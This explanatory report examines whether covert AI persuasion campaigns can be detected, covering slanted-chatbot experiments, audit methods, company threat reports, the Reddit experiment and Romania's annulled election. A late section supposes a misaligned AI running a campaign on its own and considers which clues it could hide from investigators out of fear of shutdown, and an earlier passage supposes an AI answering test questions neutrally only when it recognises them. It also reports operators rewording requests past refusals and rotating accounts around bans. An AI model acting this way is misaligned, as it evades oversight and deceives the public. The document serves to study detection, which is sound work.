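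Chatbots with a political slant can change people's political decisions. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Democrats and Republicans to divide a city's money among four services, then discuss their choices with a chatbot. After talking to one with a conservative slant, Democrats cut education's share by 5.7 percentage points on average and raised the share for veterans by 5.5. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found in an experiment with 2,004 people that slanted summaries in search results can also change attitudes and support for policies.

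In all these experiments, the researchers chose the topic and made sure everyone encountered it. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what happens when people mostly choose their own topics. They built a general-purpose chatbot and paid 3,160 people to use it. After four weeks, they secretly instructed it to argue against some users' views on universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation.

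Eight weeks of this moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on a five-point scale. In a vote on a basic income of $1,500 a month, that would shift support by about one percentage point. The estimate was too uncertain to rule out no change. A single conversation in which a chatbot openly argued its case moved people's views about ten times as far.

The effect was small partly because basic income rarely came up. Velez and colleagues added economic news and suggested conversation topics to create more openings, but 40 percent of the targeted users still never saw a mention of it. Users whose habits gave the chatbot more openings had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as other users, but their views didn't move any further. A passing mention may be much less persuasive than a real discussion.

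A side experiment supports this. The researchers paid users to discuss social media with a chatbot that favoured it, and the users' views moved by 0.17 standard deviations, close to what Jakesch and colleagues had found. The earlier experiments are therefore probably a fair guide to how discussing a topic with a slanted assistant affects people's views, but not to how often people would have such discussions.

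This is the best evidence so far on covert persuasion by an everyday chatbot, and it is fairly reassuring. But it covers one topic over eight weeks, the instructions were deliberately restrained, and the researchers did not try training a model to be more persuasive, which a company could do. The effect would probably have been even smaller on a more divisive issue, because few people had firm views on basic income.

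### Do people notice, and do warnings help?

Shopping is a useful comparison because researchers can observe what people choose as well as what they say they believe. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 people pick an e-book from a catalogue in which a fifth of the titles were secretly sponsored. People picked a sponsored book 22 percent of the time with an ordinary search engine, close to the 20 percent expected by chance, and 61 percent of the time with a chatbot that promoted the sponsored books. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its aim, the figure fell to 41 percent, still about twice the rate expected by chance.

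In most of the experiments, only a minority of people noticed the slant:

| Slanted tool | How many people noticed |
|---|---|
| Writing assistant, on social media | 10% of people it agreed with, 30% of people it disagreed with |
| Chatbot, on political topics and a city budget | 54% |
| Shopping chatbot | 22%, or 15% when it hid its aim |
| Everyday chatbot, on basic income | Users rated it 0.12 points more biased on a five-point scale |

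The researchers asked about this in different ways, so the figures are only roughly comparable. Noticing the slant may not protect people. Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference in influence between people who recognised the bias and those who did not, although their sample was too small to rule out a modest benefit from recognising it.

The evidence on warnings is mixed. Dolan reports that warning people about the biased autocomplete tool made no difference, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. In the shopping experiment, a warning and clear "Sponsored" labels reduced the share of people who picked a sponsored book from 61 to 56 percent, but the difference was not statistically significant. However, in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) found that a short warning roughly halved the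 influence of a persuasive chatbot in experiments with 3,208 Americans. The warning explained that people can instruct language models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively.

Distrust of the source also seems to help. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, researchers told some people that ChatGPT's training data favoured the opposing party, and this made ChatGPT less persuasive. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, found that people making medical decisions followed fewer incorrect AI suggestions when the researchers emphasised how often the AI was wrong.

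One possible explanation is that people can discount an argument once they distrust whoever is making it, whereas autocomplete suggestions become part of their own writing. Nobody has tested this directly. The operator of a covert campaign would not warn anyone, so warnings would have to come from schools, journalists or regulators, who might not know which chatbot was slanted.

### What the Grok incident shows

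In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball. Journalists reported this within a day or so, and xAI soon said that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt. *Don't Change My View* (Kröger and Barkett, 2025) notes that the company never published the altered prompt.

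People caught this change quickly because the answers were plainly off topic. Someone who asks about baseball and gets an answer about South Africa can tell something is wrong without a statistical test. Grok also posts publicly on X, where users could compare its answers. If it had given these answers only in private chats about South Africa, many users would have had no reason to find them odd.

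The basic income experiment shows how much harder a subtle slant is to notice. Users did rate the slanted chatbot as slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to recommend it. But the researchers could only detect this by comparing survey answers from about 2,000 people, some of whom had used an unaltered version. Ordinary users can't make that comparison. Velez and colleagues reasonably argue that a company that slanted its chatbot more strongly would be easier to catch and might lose customers. A weak slant could still last for years, and nobody knows whether its effects would add up. The experiment's weekly surveys gave no clear sign that they did.

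### Asking the same questions again

Outsiders can test whether a chatbot's answers have changed, and Kröger and Barkett describe a way to do this without access to the model's inner workings. An auditor asks a fixed set of questions several times each, then does the same again later. Software turns each answer into a vector, as in narrative tracking, and measures how similar the average vectors of the two batches are. The auditor then shuffles the answers to each question between the batches many times. If fewer than 5 percent of the shuffles produce batches as dissimilar as the real ones, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

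They tested the method on three models by adding religious views or belief in a conspiracy theory to the system prompt. In 600 tests, it caught 407 of 417 altered prompts and wrongly flagged 5 of 183 unaltered ones. It worked even when the prompt instructed the model to hide its belief in the conspiracy theory and the questions were only about general politics.

The method is so sensitive that even a typing error in the system prompt can trigger it. An auditor who tested 100 topics every day at the 5 percent threshold would also expect about five false alarms a day even if nothing had changed. Kröger and Barkett did not test whether the method can detect slants that come from retraining. Because it detects only changes, it would miss a chatbot that had been slanted since its release.

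Chatbots' answers also drift for innocent reasons, such as software updates and new information from web searches. *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) had chatbots score presidential actions every day. After 25 days, several models' scores had moved by 0.46 to 0.62 points on average, while the same models differed from other chatbots by 0.67 to 0.88 points on any given day. Drift that large could easily hide a small deliberate slant.

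An auditor could reduce this problem by tracking many models and questions at once, since a news event should affect most chatbots, while a hidden instruction would affect only one. Audits on this scale are feasible. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) collected answers from 12 models to more than 12,000 questions over more than 100 days.

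A harder problem is that a chatbot's answers depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models, all of which answered standard audit questions more like Democrats than Republicans. When the person asking was openly conservative, this lean disappeared and in several cases reversed. An audit that uses one standard prompt may therefore partly measure how a model adjusts its answers to someone who seems to be an auditor.

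Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, simulated private chatbot conversations by inventing users with different political identities. In 7,500 conversations with six AI systems, these users revealed their politics through small talk, asked a question, and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's GPT adapted its position to every kind of user, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude gave strongly conservative users an answer 35 percent of the time and almost never answered anyone else.

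The same study compared two versions of Grok and found a subtle change that users would probably miss. Grok 3 adapted its answers on abortion to both liberals and conservatives, but Grok 4.3 did so only for conservatives. Timoneda notes that a single bias score would not have revealed this, because Grok's average position stayed the same. There is no evidence that xAI intended the change to persuade users, and an audit of answers cannot establish intent.

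Developers run their own bias tests. OpenAI grades answers to about 500 questions, each written with five different political slants, and Anthropic asks Claude to argue opposing positions and compares the results. These tests use single questions instead of longer conversations. A company that wanted to hide a slant could also pass its own tests, and a misaligned AI might recognise test questions and answer only those neutrally. Audits are therefore more convincing when outsiders run them and the questions resemble ordinary use.

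### Records of real conversations

The company that runs a chatbot can check its logs to see what the chatbot told people. It could find, for example, that answers about safety audits became more negative on the day someone edited the system prompt. But if the company is responsible for the slant, outsiders would need a regulator, a court or a whistleblower to get this evidence.

Researchers can also use logs to see how often a campaign would have a chance to persuade users. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's analysis of 250,000 US conversations with Claude from September 2026, shortly before the midterm elections. About 0.5 percent concerned elections or voting, and roughly 6 percent touched on politics, public policy or social issues.

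Users can provide some of the same evidence without the company's cooperation. For *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), 300 people requested their ChatGPT histories under EU data protection law and donated them to researchers. In the basic income experiment, targeted users averaged 1.8 to 3.0 conversations that mentioned the subject, depending on which side the chatbot took. At that rate, 300 donors would supply 540 to 900 relevant conversations over eight weeks. An investigator who already suspected a slant on that subject could learn a lot from these conversations. An investigator with no particular subject in mind would have to search for small slants on hundreds of issues, most with far fewer conversations.

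Donors also aren't typical users. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that public collections of chats cannot show how often users in general discuss politics, because people choose whether to share their conversations. The same problem would affect an estimate of how many users had received slanted answers.

### Comparing users with non-users

None of these records shows whether a slanted chatbot changed anyone's mind. A panel survey could compare people who use it with people who don't. Suppose support for the audit law fell by eight points among users and three points among non-users. The chatbot might have caused the extra five-point drop, but its users might also be younger, work more often in technology, or follow different news, and any of these could have turned them against the law.

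Researchers can compare users with non-users of the same age, education and occupation, but they cannot match people on everything that matters. Comparing users of two rival chatbots would help somewhat, since both groups have chosen to use AI. Non-users may also hear the chatbot's arguments from friends who use it, which would make the effect look smaller than it is. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison.

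Small effects would be very hard to find even without these problems. Velez and colleagues randomly assigned people to groups, which removes the problem of users differing from the start, and asked more than 2,300 of them about basic income each week. They detected no effect in any of the seven weekly surveys.

### Why words are easier to trace than attitudes

Researchers have measured one influence of chatbots on a large population by tracking the spread of words that chatbots use especially often. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found early signs of this spread in talks at machine-learning conferences. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) looked for it in everyday speech, and the researchers have since extended their data to April 2026.

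They first had GPT models edit human-written text and recorded which words the models added most often. "Delve" ranked at or near the top for the early models. They then counted how many podcast episodes contained each word, using 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted conversation. To estimate how common "delve" would have been without ChatGPT, they combined other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Between 13 and 18 months after the release, "delve" appeared in about 44 percent more science and technology podcast episodes than expected.

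An experiment with 496 people showed how this could happen. Participants played a picture game with a chatbot that used particular words, such as "mug" instead of "cup". When they later described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, they used the chatbot's word 58 percent of the time and the alternative 23 percent of the time. Only 3 percent of participants had noticed anything about the chatbot's vocabulary.

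This is good evidence that chatbots can influence a population without people noticing, but a change in attitude would be much harder to trace than a change in vocabulary. Yakura and colleagues could test the models to find out in advance which words to look for. They also had years of recordings from before ChatGPT, but nobody can go back to 2022 and ask people what they thought of safety audits. There were few other reasons for people to start saying "delve", while a scandal or a rise in unemployment could easily change support for a law.

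The researchers also knew where to look for the cause because, for about 18 months, most chatbot users used the same model. People now use many models from several companies, and those models keep changing. "Delve" became less common after people began to associate it with AI and OpenAI's newer models used it less. In the last six months of the data, it appeared in 15 percent fewer science and technology podcasts than expected.

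## How have covert AI campaigns been discovered so far?

Investigators have uncovered covert AI campaigns by examining suspicious accounts, following up on tips, and reading what operators typed into chatbots. The operators of one campaign revealed it themselves. No campaign is known to have been discovered because someone noticed a change in public opinion.

### An experiment on Reddit

From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich secretly posted AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with almost four million users. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to anyone whose reply changes their view.

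The researchers' preliminary write-up, *Can AI Change Your View?*, covers 1,061 posts. For each one, language models wrote 16 possible replies and another model picked the best in a knockout tournament. An account published the winner after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes. For some posts, a model first guessed the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from their last 100 posts and comments, to help tailor the reply. A researcher checked every comment for harmful content. Even so, the accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

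Tailored replies earned a delta 18 percent of the time, untailored ones 17 percent, replies from a model trained on the forum's past successes 9 percent, and human replies 3 percent. The comparison with humans favors the AI because the human figure includes every hasty reply, while each AI comment had won a tournament. But the tailored replies also had a higher success rate than 99 percent of the forum's frequent commenters.

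The researchers excluded 583 posts that later disappeared from the forum. If the three kinds of reply were equally common among the remaining 478 posts, about 70 people awarded a delta. That is a small number, and a delta shows only what someone said at the time, in a forum where people ask to be persuaded.

The researchers wrote that users never suggested that AI might have written the comments. Reddit's filters had caught 21 of the 34 accounts, but the forum's moderators learned of the experiment from the researchers, who had planned to disclose it once it ended. The moderators told users in late April 2025.

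The operators confessed, so this case has unusually good ground truth. The filters caught 62 percent of the accounts, yet the campaign ran for four months. Catching a suspicious account doesn't reveal whether it belongs to a campaign or which other accounts are involved.

### Accounts that investigators noticed

In its August 2026 threat report, Meta described 35 accounts run from Iran, 31 of them on Instagram. They posed as activists, students and graphic designers in American cities such as San Diego and Atlanta. They ran political meme pages, criticised Republicans, and tagged real journalists and politicians in the hope of collaborating with them. About 79,400 accounts followed them. The operators used only internet addresses in the United States and Canada, but Meta still found links to Iran in an internal investigation. Meta does not say what prompted the investigation.

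The Iranian campaign that Frenkel and colleagues reported in the New York Times on 18 September 2026 is probably the same one. A reprint of their article, *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps* (2026), describes the same tactics and says the campaign had nearly 80,000 followers. However, unnamed US officials and security researchers told the Times that AI agents had created the accounts, while Meta says only that some of the content was AI-generated. This counts as a case of Meta finding a campaign that ran largely without people only if the Times's sources did not exaggerate.

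The Times also reported a campaign backed by the Chinese state and two that investigators traced to private companies in Israel. One of these companies was IntelEye, founded by former employees of the spyware firm NSO Group. Its agents created thousands of accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X and used them to comment on Israel's 2026 national elections. The campaigns were crude. US intelligence, technology companies and security researchers noticed them, but the article does not explain what revealed them.

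Meta found some use of generative AI in every influence network it described in August. It says it identified the networks through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis. Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against campaigns that use AI, but its evidence covers only the campaigns it caught.

### What operators typed into chatbots

AI companies can sometimes see a campaign while its operators are still planning it. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes nine influence operations that used its Claude models. Anthropic says it found seven through its own detection systems and investigations, and two through tips. All Eyes on Wagner, a project that investigates the Russian mercenary group Wagner, provided the tip about an operation in the Central African Republic, and OpenAI provided the one concerning Kenya.

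One of the nine left an obvious public trace. On 11 September 2025, supposedly independent local news sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between the Democratic Republic of Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other. The sites belonged to a network of about 70 that shared a hosting setup. Anthropic traced the network to LKM Company, a French advertising agency. The network had published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages and supported different political sides, apparently depending on who was paying.

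Other operators revealed who they were in their conversations with the AI. Three Iranian users hid their location to get around the block on Claude in Iran, but then repeatedly told Claude where they were, which institution they worked for and what they did there.

Some of the operations had audiences too small for national polls to detect them. People linked to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, had an AI agent study about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real activist and then impersonate him in conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realise he was being impersonated. Another user, whom Anthropic linked to officials of the United Arab Emirates, wrote testimony for two people to deliver at the UN Human Rights Council.

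OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (8 October 2026) described two more operations. OpenAI named the Russian one "Dark Clark" after Mia Clark, an invented person who fronted a fake research body called the Social Research Center. The operation tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America and to influence politics in countries such as Argentina and Bolivia. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to an unknown superior, and these reports described the centre.

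The centre's local employees apparently did not know they were working for Russians. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published seemed to be the employees' own research, not AI-generated text.

The second operation, Iran's "Bogus Bylines", placed almost 100 articles under the names of invented journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that these operations were the first OpenAI had rated as high-impact.

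OpenAI and Anthropic both rate campaigns on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. A rating of 1 means the content stayed within one community on one platform. The scale measures how far a campaign spread and whether it drew wide public attention or affected policy, but not whether it changed anyone's mind. The table includes ratings where they exist.

| Operator | Size and period | Audience | How it came to light | Reach or effect |
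|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Zurich | 34 accounts, four months in 2024–25 | One Reddit forum | Researchers disclosed it | 9–18% of replies earned a delta, against 3% for humans |
| Iranian state | 35 accounts on Meta's platforms, first half of 2026 | United States | Meta's internal investigation | About 79,400 followers |
| IntelEye, Israel | Thousands of accounts, 2026 | Israel | Platforms and US intelligence noticed | Unknown |
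| Russian operator in Bangui | One Claude account, a radio station and Telegram channels | Central African Republic | Tip from All Eyes on Wagner | 4 |
| LKM Company, France | About 70 sites and 320 X accounts, from mid-2025 | Six continents | Near-identical articles within three minutes | 2 |
| BBS Bilisim, Turkey | About 1,000 X accounts | Malaysia | Anthropic's detection systems | 2 |
| Russian state media workers | Four Claude accounts | Moldova, Latin America, Africa and RT viewers | Anthropic's detection systems | From 2,000 views to live television |
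| Iranian institutions | Three Claude accounts | Iran and abroad | Anthropic's investigation | 3 |
| One person in Bangladesh | 29 Claude accounts, at least 300 false stories | Rural Bangladesh | Anthropic's investigation | 3 |
| People linked to the MEK | At least four people | Iranians | Anthropic's investigation | 2 |
| One user in Kenya | Posts in batches of 50 | Kenya | Tip from OpenAI | 1 |
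| User linked to UAE officials | About 300 social media accounts | European politicians, the UN and social media users | Anthropic's investigation | 3 |
| "Dark Clark", Russia | A fake research centre, active in May 2026 | Latin America | Activity on ChatGPT | 5 |
| "Bogus Bylines", Iran | Almost 100 articles | Readers of news sites | Activity on ChatGPT | 4 |

Some evidence of reach comes from the operators themselves, who had reasons to exaggerate. The Russian and Iranian operators said that news outlets had picked up their false stories. BBS Bilisim, which was trying to sell its system to clients, built a dashboard that reported millions of views for its fake accounts. Anthropic could not verify those figures.

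Anthropic found that most of the content attracted little or no genuine interest. The main exceptions were operations that used state media, including television and radio. A search for coordinated social media accounts would not have found the operation in the Central African Republic, which broadcast daily on an FM station that the Wagner Group had created.

### Why polls played no part

Only the Reddit experiment measured persuasion. Anthropic says it cannot follow an operation once the content leaves its platform, and Meta counts followers and advertising spending.

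Most of these campaigns were probably too small to affect a national poll. Even if all 79,400 followers of the Iranian accounts had been American adults and had all changed their minds, national opinion would have moved by only about 0.03 percentage points. A larger campaign could also leave average opinion unchanged. IntelEye's accounts posted both for and against the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, so any effects on his overall support could have cancelled out.

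Another reason is that the investigators weren't looking at polls. Platforms investigate accounts, and AI companies investigate their users. So although opinion data didn't provide the first warning in these cases, they are a poor test of whether it could.

Some operators have collected opinion data. Meta removed 144 accounts, pages and groups that the Russian state-linked organisation ANO Dialog ran with a public relations firm. In the United States, the network promoted favourable articles about Kirill Dmitriev, a representative of the Russian president, and surveyed Americans on whether they viewed him positively. Another part of the operation surveyed Moldovans in the name of an invented research institute. The surveys often used leading questions, and the network advertised the results as trustworthy statistics. An investigator who finds an unexpected shift in a little-known poll should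 therefore check who ran it.

### Which clues would an AI leave?

People chose the goals of all these campaigns, and many of the clues came from how people work. If a misaligned AI ran the campaign against the audit law by itself, some of those clues would be missing.

| Clue | Where it appeared | If an AI ran the campaign itself |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | Reddit experiment | Probably missing |
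| Reports to a superior | "Dark Clark" | Missing, though the AI might keep notes |
| Users naming their employer | Iranian institutions | Missing |
| Tips about the people involved | Central African Republic | Missing unless the AI recruited people |
| Payments | Russian networks on Facebook | Present if the AI bought advertisements, accounts or servers |
| Office hours and holidays | Not the reported signal in any of these cases | Missing |
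| Near-identical posts, shared hosting | LKM Company | Possible, but a careful AI could avoid them |

Operators' reports to their superiors have been especially useful to investigators. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes operators in a campaign about data centres who asked ChatGPT to polish work reports that revealed their security practices. An AI acting alone would have no superiors to report to, but it would need some way to keep track of its plans over a long campaign. Several of the operations Anthropic found already kept their plans in files that the model read at the start of each session. An AI that coordinated many copies of itself might need similar files, and investigators could look for them if it ran on its developer's servers.

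The hours an operator works can reveal their time zone, but scheduling software can already hide those hours. The operator in Bangladesh, for example, used a script that queued YouTube videos a month ahead. Losing this clue would therefore matter less than losing the internal reports.

Payments would be harder to avoid. Meta found that one Russian network had spent about $27,600 on advertisements and another about $6,400. An AI could do without advertising, but it might still have to pay for phone numbers, domain names or computing power. It could pay through an intermediary or use stolen accounts, but either would create new evidence for investigators.

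An AI could also recruit staff without their knowing they worked for an AI, just as the Social Research Center's employees did honest research without knowing who really owned the organisation. However, any of the AI's staff could become suspicious and talk to a journalist.

An AI might also make fewer careless mistakes. It could know that publishing identical articles within three minutes looks suspicious, and space them out. Automation doesn't guarantee care, though, since the agent-run campaigns reported in the Times were crude enough for several organisations to notice. But the people behind those campaigns may not have minded much about losing some accounts. An AI that expected its developer to shut it down if anyone found out would have a stronger reason to be careful.

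### What open-weight models take away

Most of the Anthropic and OpenAI cases depended on the company being able to see how people used its model. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations* points out that AI companies can see activity that social media platforms and governments may not. Open-weight models remove that source of evidence.

The platforms would also lose tips from AI companies. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a ban on ChatGPT accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, the invented think tank in Israel. OpenAI tipped off Meta, which found the matching network on its own platforms. If the operators had used an open-weight model, OpenAI would have had nothing to share, and Meta might have taken much longer to find the network, because only about 200 accounts followed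 its Facebook pages and another 200 followed its Instagram accounts.

A hosted model may also refuse to help. One operator wanted Claude to name real people in the Central African Republic as militants so that security forces would act against them, and Claude refused. Such refusals have limited value, because that operator switched to anonymous sources, and BBS Bilisim negotiated milder wording when Claude objected. With an open-weight model, the operator can remove most refusals in advance, as the groups in the Times mostly had.

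The company that made an open-weight model also can't cut off an operator who runs it on private hardware. Operators can get around bans on hosted models too. The operator in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts. Anthropic found the Kenyan operation after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to OpenAI's platform after an earlier ban. Bans still slow operators down and give investigators more chances to find them.

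Posts, accounts, websites and payments remain visible whichever model an operator uses. Investigators found the campaigns described in the Times even though the operators used open-weight models. The main effect of using such models is probably to delay detection, because Anthropic can sometimes stop an operation before it publishes anything, whereas platforms usually see one only once its content is circulating.

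### The campaigns nobody caught

All of these cases except the Reddit experiment are known because someone caught them, so they cannot show how many campaigns went undetected. For example, Anthropic's report could look the same whether the company catches 90 percent of the influence operations on its service or 10 percent. Nine known cases would imply about one missed case at the higher rate and about 81 at the lower rate.

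The real calculation is harder because Anthropic describes its published cases as the most notable and novel it found rather than a complete list, and because it sees only operations that use Claude.

The low engagement with most known campaigns is similarly hard to interpret. Companies often catch operations before they have built an audience, and careless operators are easier to catch, both of which would make known campaigns less effective on average than undetected ones. But when a campaign reaches more people, more of them can notice something wrong, and companies may prefer to publicise their most striking cases. These biases would have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the known cases which biases are larger.

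The method ecologists use to count animals they cannot all see could help a little in estimating how many campaigns go undetected. Suppose one company finds 12 campaigns, another finds 10, and four appear on both lists. The second company found a third of the first company's campaigns. If it also found a third of all campaigns, there were about 30, including 12 that neither company found.

This estimate works only if the two searches are independent and all campaigns are equally easy to find. AI companies and platforms share tips, so their lists overlap more than they otherwise would. Campaigns that are hard for one company to find will often be hard for the other to find. Both problems would usually make the estimate too low, so it is best read as a rough minimum.

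A more direct approach is to run harmless campaigns and count how many the platforms catch, as the NATO centre in Latvia does with the fake engagement it buys. The Reddit experiment was an accidental test of this kind, but it also showed that such tests can go badly wrong. Retraction Watch reports that the moderators filed a complaint with the university and that the principal investigator received a formal warning. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen.

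The researchers argued that asking for consent would have made the study impossible. A test of detection could avoid part of this problem, because its subjects would be the platform's investigators, not its users. The platform's management could approve the test without telling the investigators, and the audience could be volunteers who had agreed to see some fake accounts. The campaign could promote a fictional claim, as Antonakaki and Ioannidis did in their Telegram data. The results would still be weak evidence of how well investigators could detect operators with far more time, money or skill than the testers.

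## Can a covert campaign be told apart from an organic shift?

Suppose support for the audit law fell from 60 to 48 percent, and investigators then found 5,000 fake accounts that had attacked the law for two years. Many people would conclude that the accounts had turned the public against it. That conclusion combines three claims: opinion shifted, a covert campaign existed, and the campaign caused the shift.

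Surveys can show that opinion moved, and account data, chatbot logs or payments can show that a campaign existed. Even combined, they don't show that the campaign caused the shift. For example, a corruption scandal at an audit agency could have moved opinion about the agency while the campaign's fake accounts interacted mostly with each other.

### Romania's annulled election

On 24 November 2024, the far-right candidate Călin Georgescu unexpectedly won the first round of Romania's presidential election. He was so little known that Romanians searched Google for his name nearly two million times that night, according to DFRLab's *Rise of unknown Romanian presidential candidate* (2024). OSW's *Romania* (2024) reports that he won 22.95 percent of the vote, ahead of the centrist Elena Lasconi with 19.17 percent and Prime Minister Marcel Ciolacu with 19.15 percent.

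Polls had put Georgescu below 1 percent four weeks earlier and at 10.6 percent on 20–21 November, according to *Manipularea algoritmilor și instrumentalizarea influencerilor* (2025) by VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign digital interference. Opinion had clearly moved, but it is hard to tell how much of the remaining 12 points in his election result came from a late surge and how much from polling error.

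The exit polls suggest that polling error played a large part. Their respondents had just voted, so a late change of mind can't explain the mistakes. *Călin Georgescu’s unexpected rise changes Romanian politics* (Pop-Eleches, 2024) notes that the exit polls put Georgescu two points behind Lasconi, but he finished almost four points ahead. The exit polls left out voters abroad, who strongly favoured him, but there were too few of them to explain more than about one point of this error. Pollsters were probably missing some of his supporters all along.

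The evidence of a hidden campaign is strong. VIGINUM drew mainly on declassified Romanian documents, press investigations and information from TikTok. About 25,000 TikTok accounts that supported Georgescu became very active two weeks before the vote. Of these, 797 had existed since 2016 but did very little until 11 November. Telegram and Discord channels carried ready-made videos, instructions for editing them so that TikTok would treat them as original, and instructions to praise Georgescu under other candidates' posts.

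Sincere supporters probably did some of this. TikTok described the activity to the Romanian authorities as the work of "coordinated volunteers". But TikTok also removed a network of 27,217 fake accounts run by a seller of fake engagement. These accounts promoted a nationalist party and, to a lesser extent, Georgescu. They had only 70,800 followers between them, according to VSquare, but the follower count understates their reach because they mostly commented on other people's posts.

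The campaign also used more than 100 influencers, who had over eight million active followers in total. They were paid to describe the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, and coordinated accounts then filled the comments with Georgescu's name. Romania's interior ministry found that most of the influencers did not know they were promoting a particular candidate.

It is less clear how much of this involved AI. In its decision, the Constitutional Court cited the use of AI, but a campaign could have done most of what VIGINUM describes without it, using instructed volunteers, bought comments and paid influencers.

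Romania's Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. The authorities published the declassified intelligence two days later, and on 6 December the court unanimously annulled the whole election (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2024). The court's reasoning, as summarised in the Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025), was that undisclosed digital methods and undeclared money had manipulated voters and denied the candidates equal opportunities.

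A court can annul an election on weaker proof of cause than a scientist would need. The Venice Commission, which advises European governments on constitutional law, says courts must be able to annul an election if irregularities "may have affected the outcome". In Romania, even a very small effect could have changed the outcome, because fewer than 3,000 votes decided whether Lasconi or Ciolacu reached the runoff. The annulment therefore doesn't establish that the campaign gave Georgescu his 23 percent, or even most of it.

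VIGINUM itself cautions that high visibility online is not enough to explain a vote. Pop-Eleches, a political scientist at Princeton, surveyed 2,100 Romanians in the week before the election and found that Georgescu's supporters were unusually dissatisfied with the economy and democracy and had little trust in parliament or political parties. Lasconi's supporters were also dissatisfied, though less so, and disagreed with Georgescu's supporters on almost everything else. Both candidates did better than expected, which suggests a broad protest vote.

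Georgescu had other advantages. Some Orthodox priests reportedly supported him, and the Constitutional Court had already barred another prominent nationalist from running. Three days before the vote, the electoral authority ordered him to take down his online campaign material, which let him present himself as a victim of the establishment.

The authorities barred Georgescu from the May 2025 rerun, but another nationalist, George Simion, won about 41 percent in the first round before losing the runoff. Many voters evidently still wanted such a candidate after the TikTok campaign ended, although some of the campaign's effects may have lasted too.

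### Who paid for it?

Finding a campaign does not reveal who was behind it. In December 2024, the news site Snoop.ro reported that Romania's tax authority had traced payment for an influencer campaign to the National Liberal Party, which had its own candidate. The campaign received 2.4 million views, according to Euronews (2024).

The party's agency, Kensington Communication, denies promoting Georgescu. It says it chose the hashtag "balance and sincerity" and that someone changed it to "balance and verticality" on the platform that hired the influencers (Spotmedia, *The company that carried out PNL's TikTok campaigns denies promoting Călin Georgescu*). The agency filed a criminal complaint. Two years later, on 4 December 2026, Neag and Cristea reported in *Doi ani de la alegerile anulate* that the case was still open.

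Prosecutors have made more progress with Bogdan Peșchir, a businessman who gave money to TikTok users promoting Georgescu. In October 2026, they sent him to trial for 874 alleged acts of bribing voters (Ilie, 2026, *Bogdan Peșchir, finanțatorul campaniei pe TikTok a lui Călin Georgescu*). They allege that he put millions of euros into promoting a candidate who had declared no campaign spending (Buciu, 2026, *Stenograme*). Peșchir says he attached no political conditions to his donations.

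The authorities also blame Russia. In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, called Georgescu "the beneficiary of Russia's hybrid war actions", according to Romania Insider's *Former presidential candidate Călin Georgescu sent to trial*. A businessman, a foreign state and someone who hijacked a rival party's advertising could all have helped him, with or without each other's knowledge.

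### The dispute over American data centres

Romania had both a large shift and a large campaign, but the campaign in the American dispute over data centres was tiny. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes a group of ChatGPT accounts, probably run by a private Chinese company that worked for provincial governments. The operators posed as Americans and posted comments and comic strips on X that blamed data centres for rising electricity bills.

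OpenAI found no evidence that the campaign had spread meaningfully beyond its own accounts, and did not claim that it had changed public opinion. The operators took their argument from real news. They asked ChatGPT for comics based on a regional newspaper's reports about the price of reserving power for the grid, then posted the comics next to links to genuine articles.

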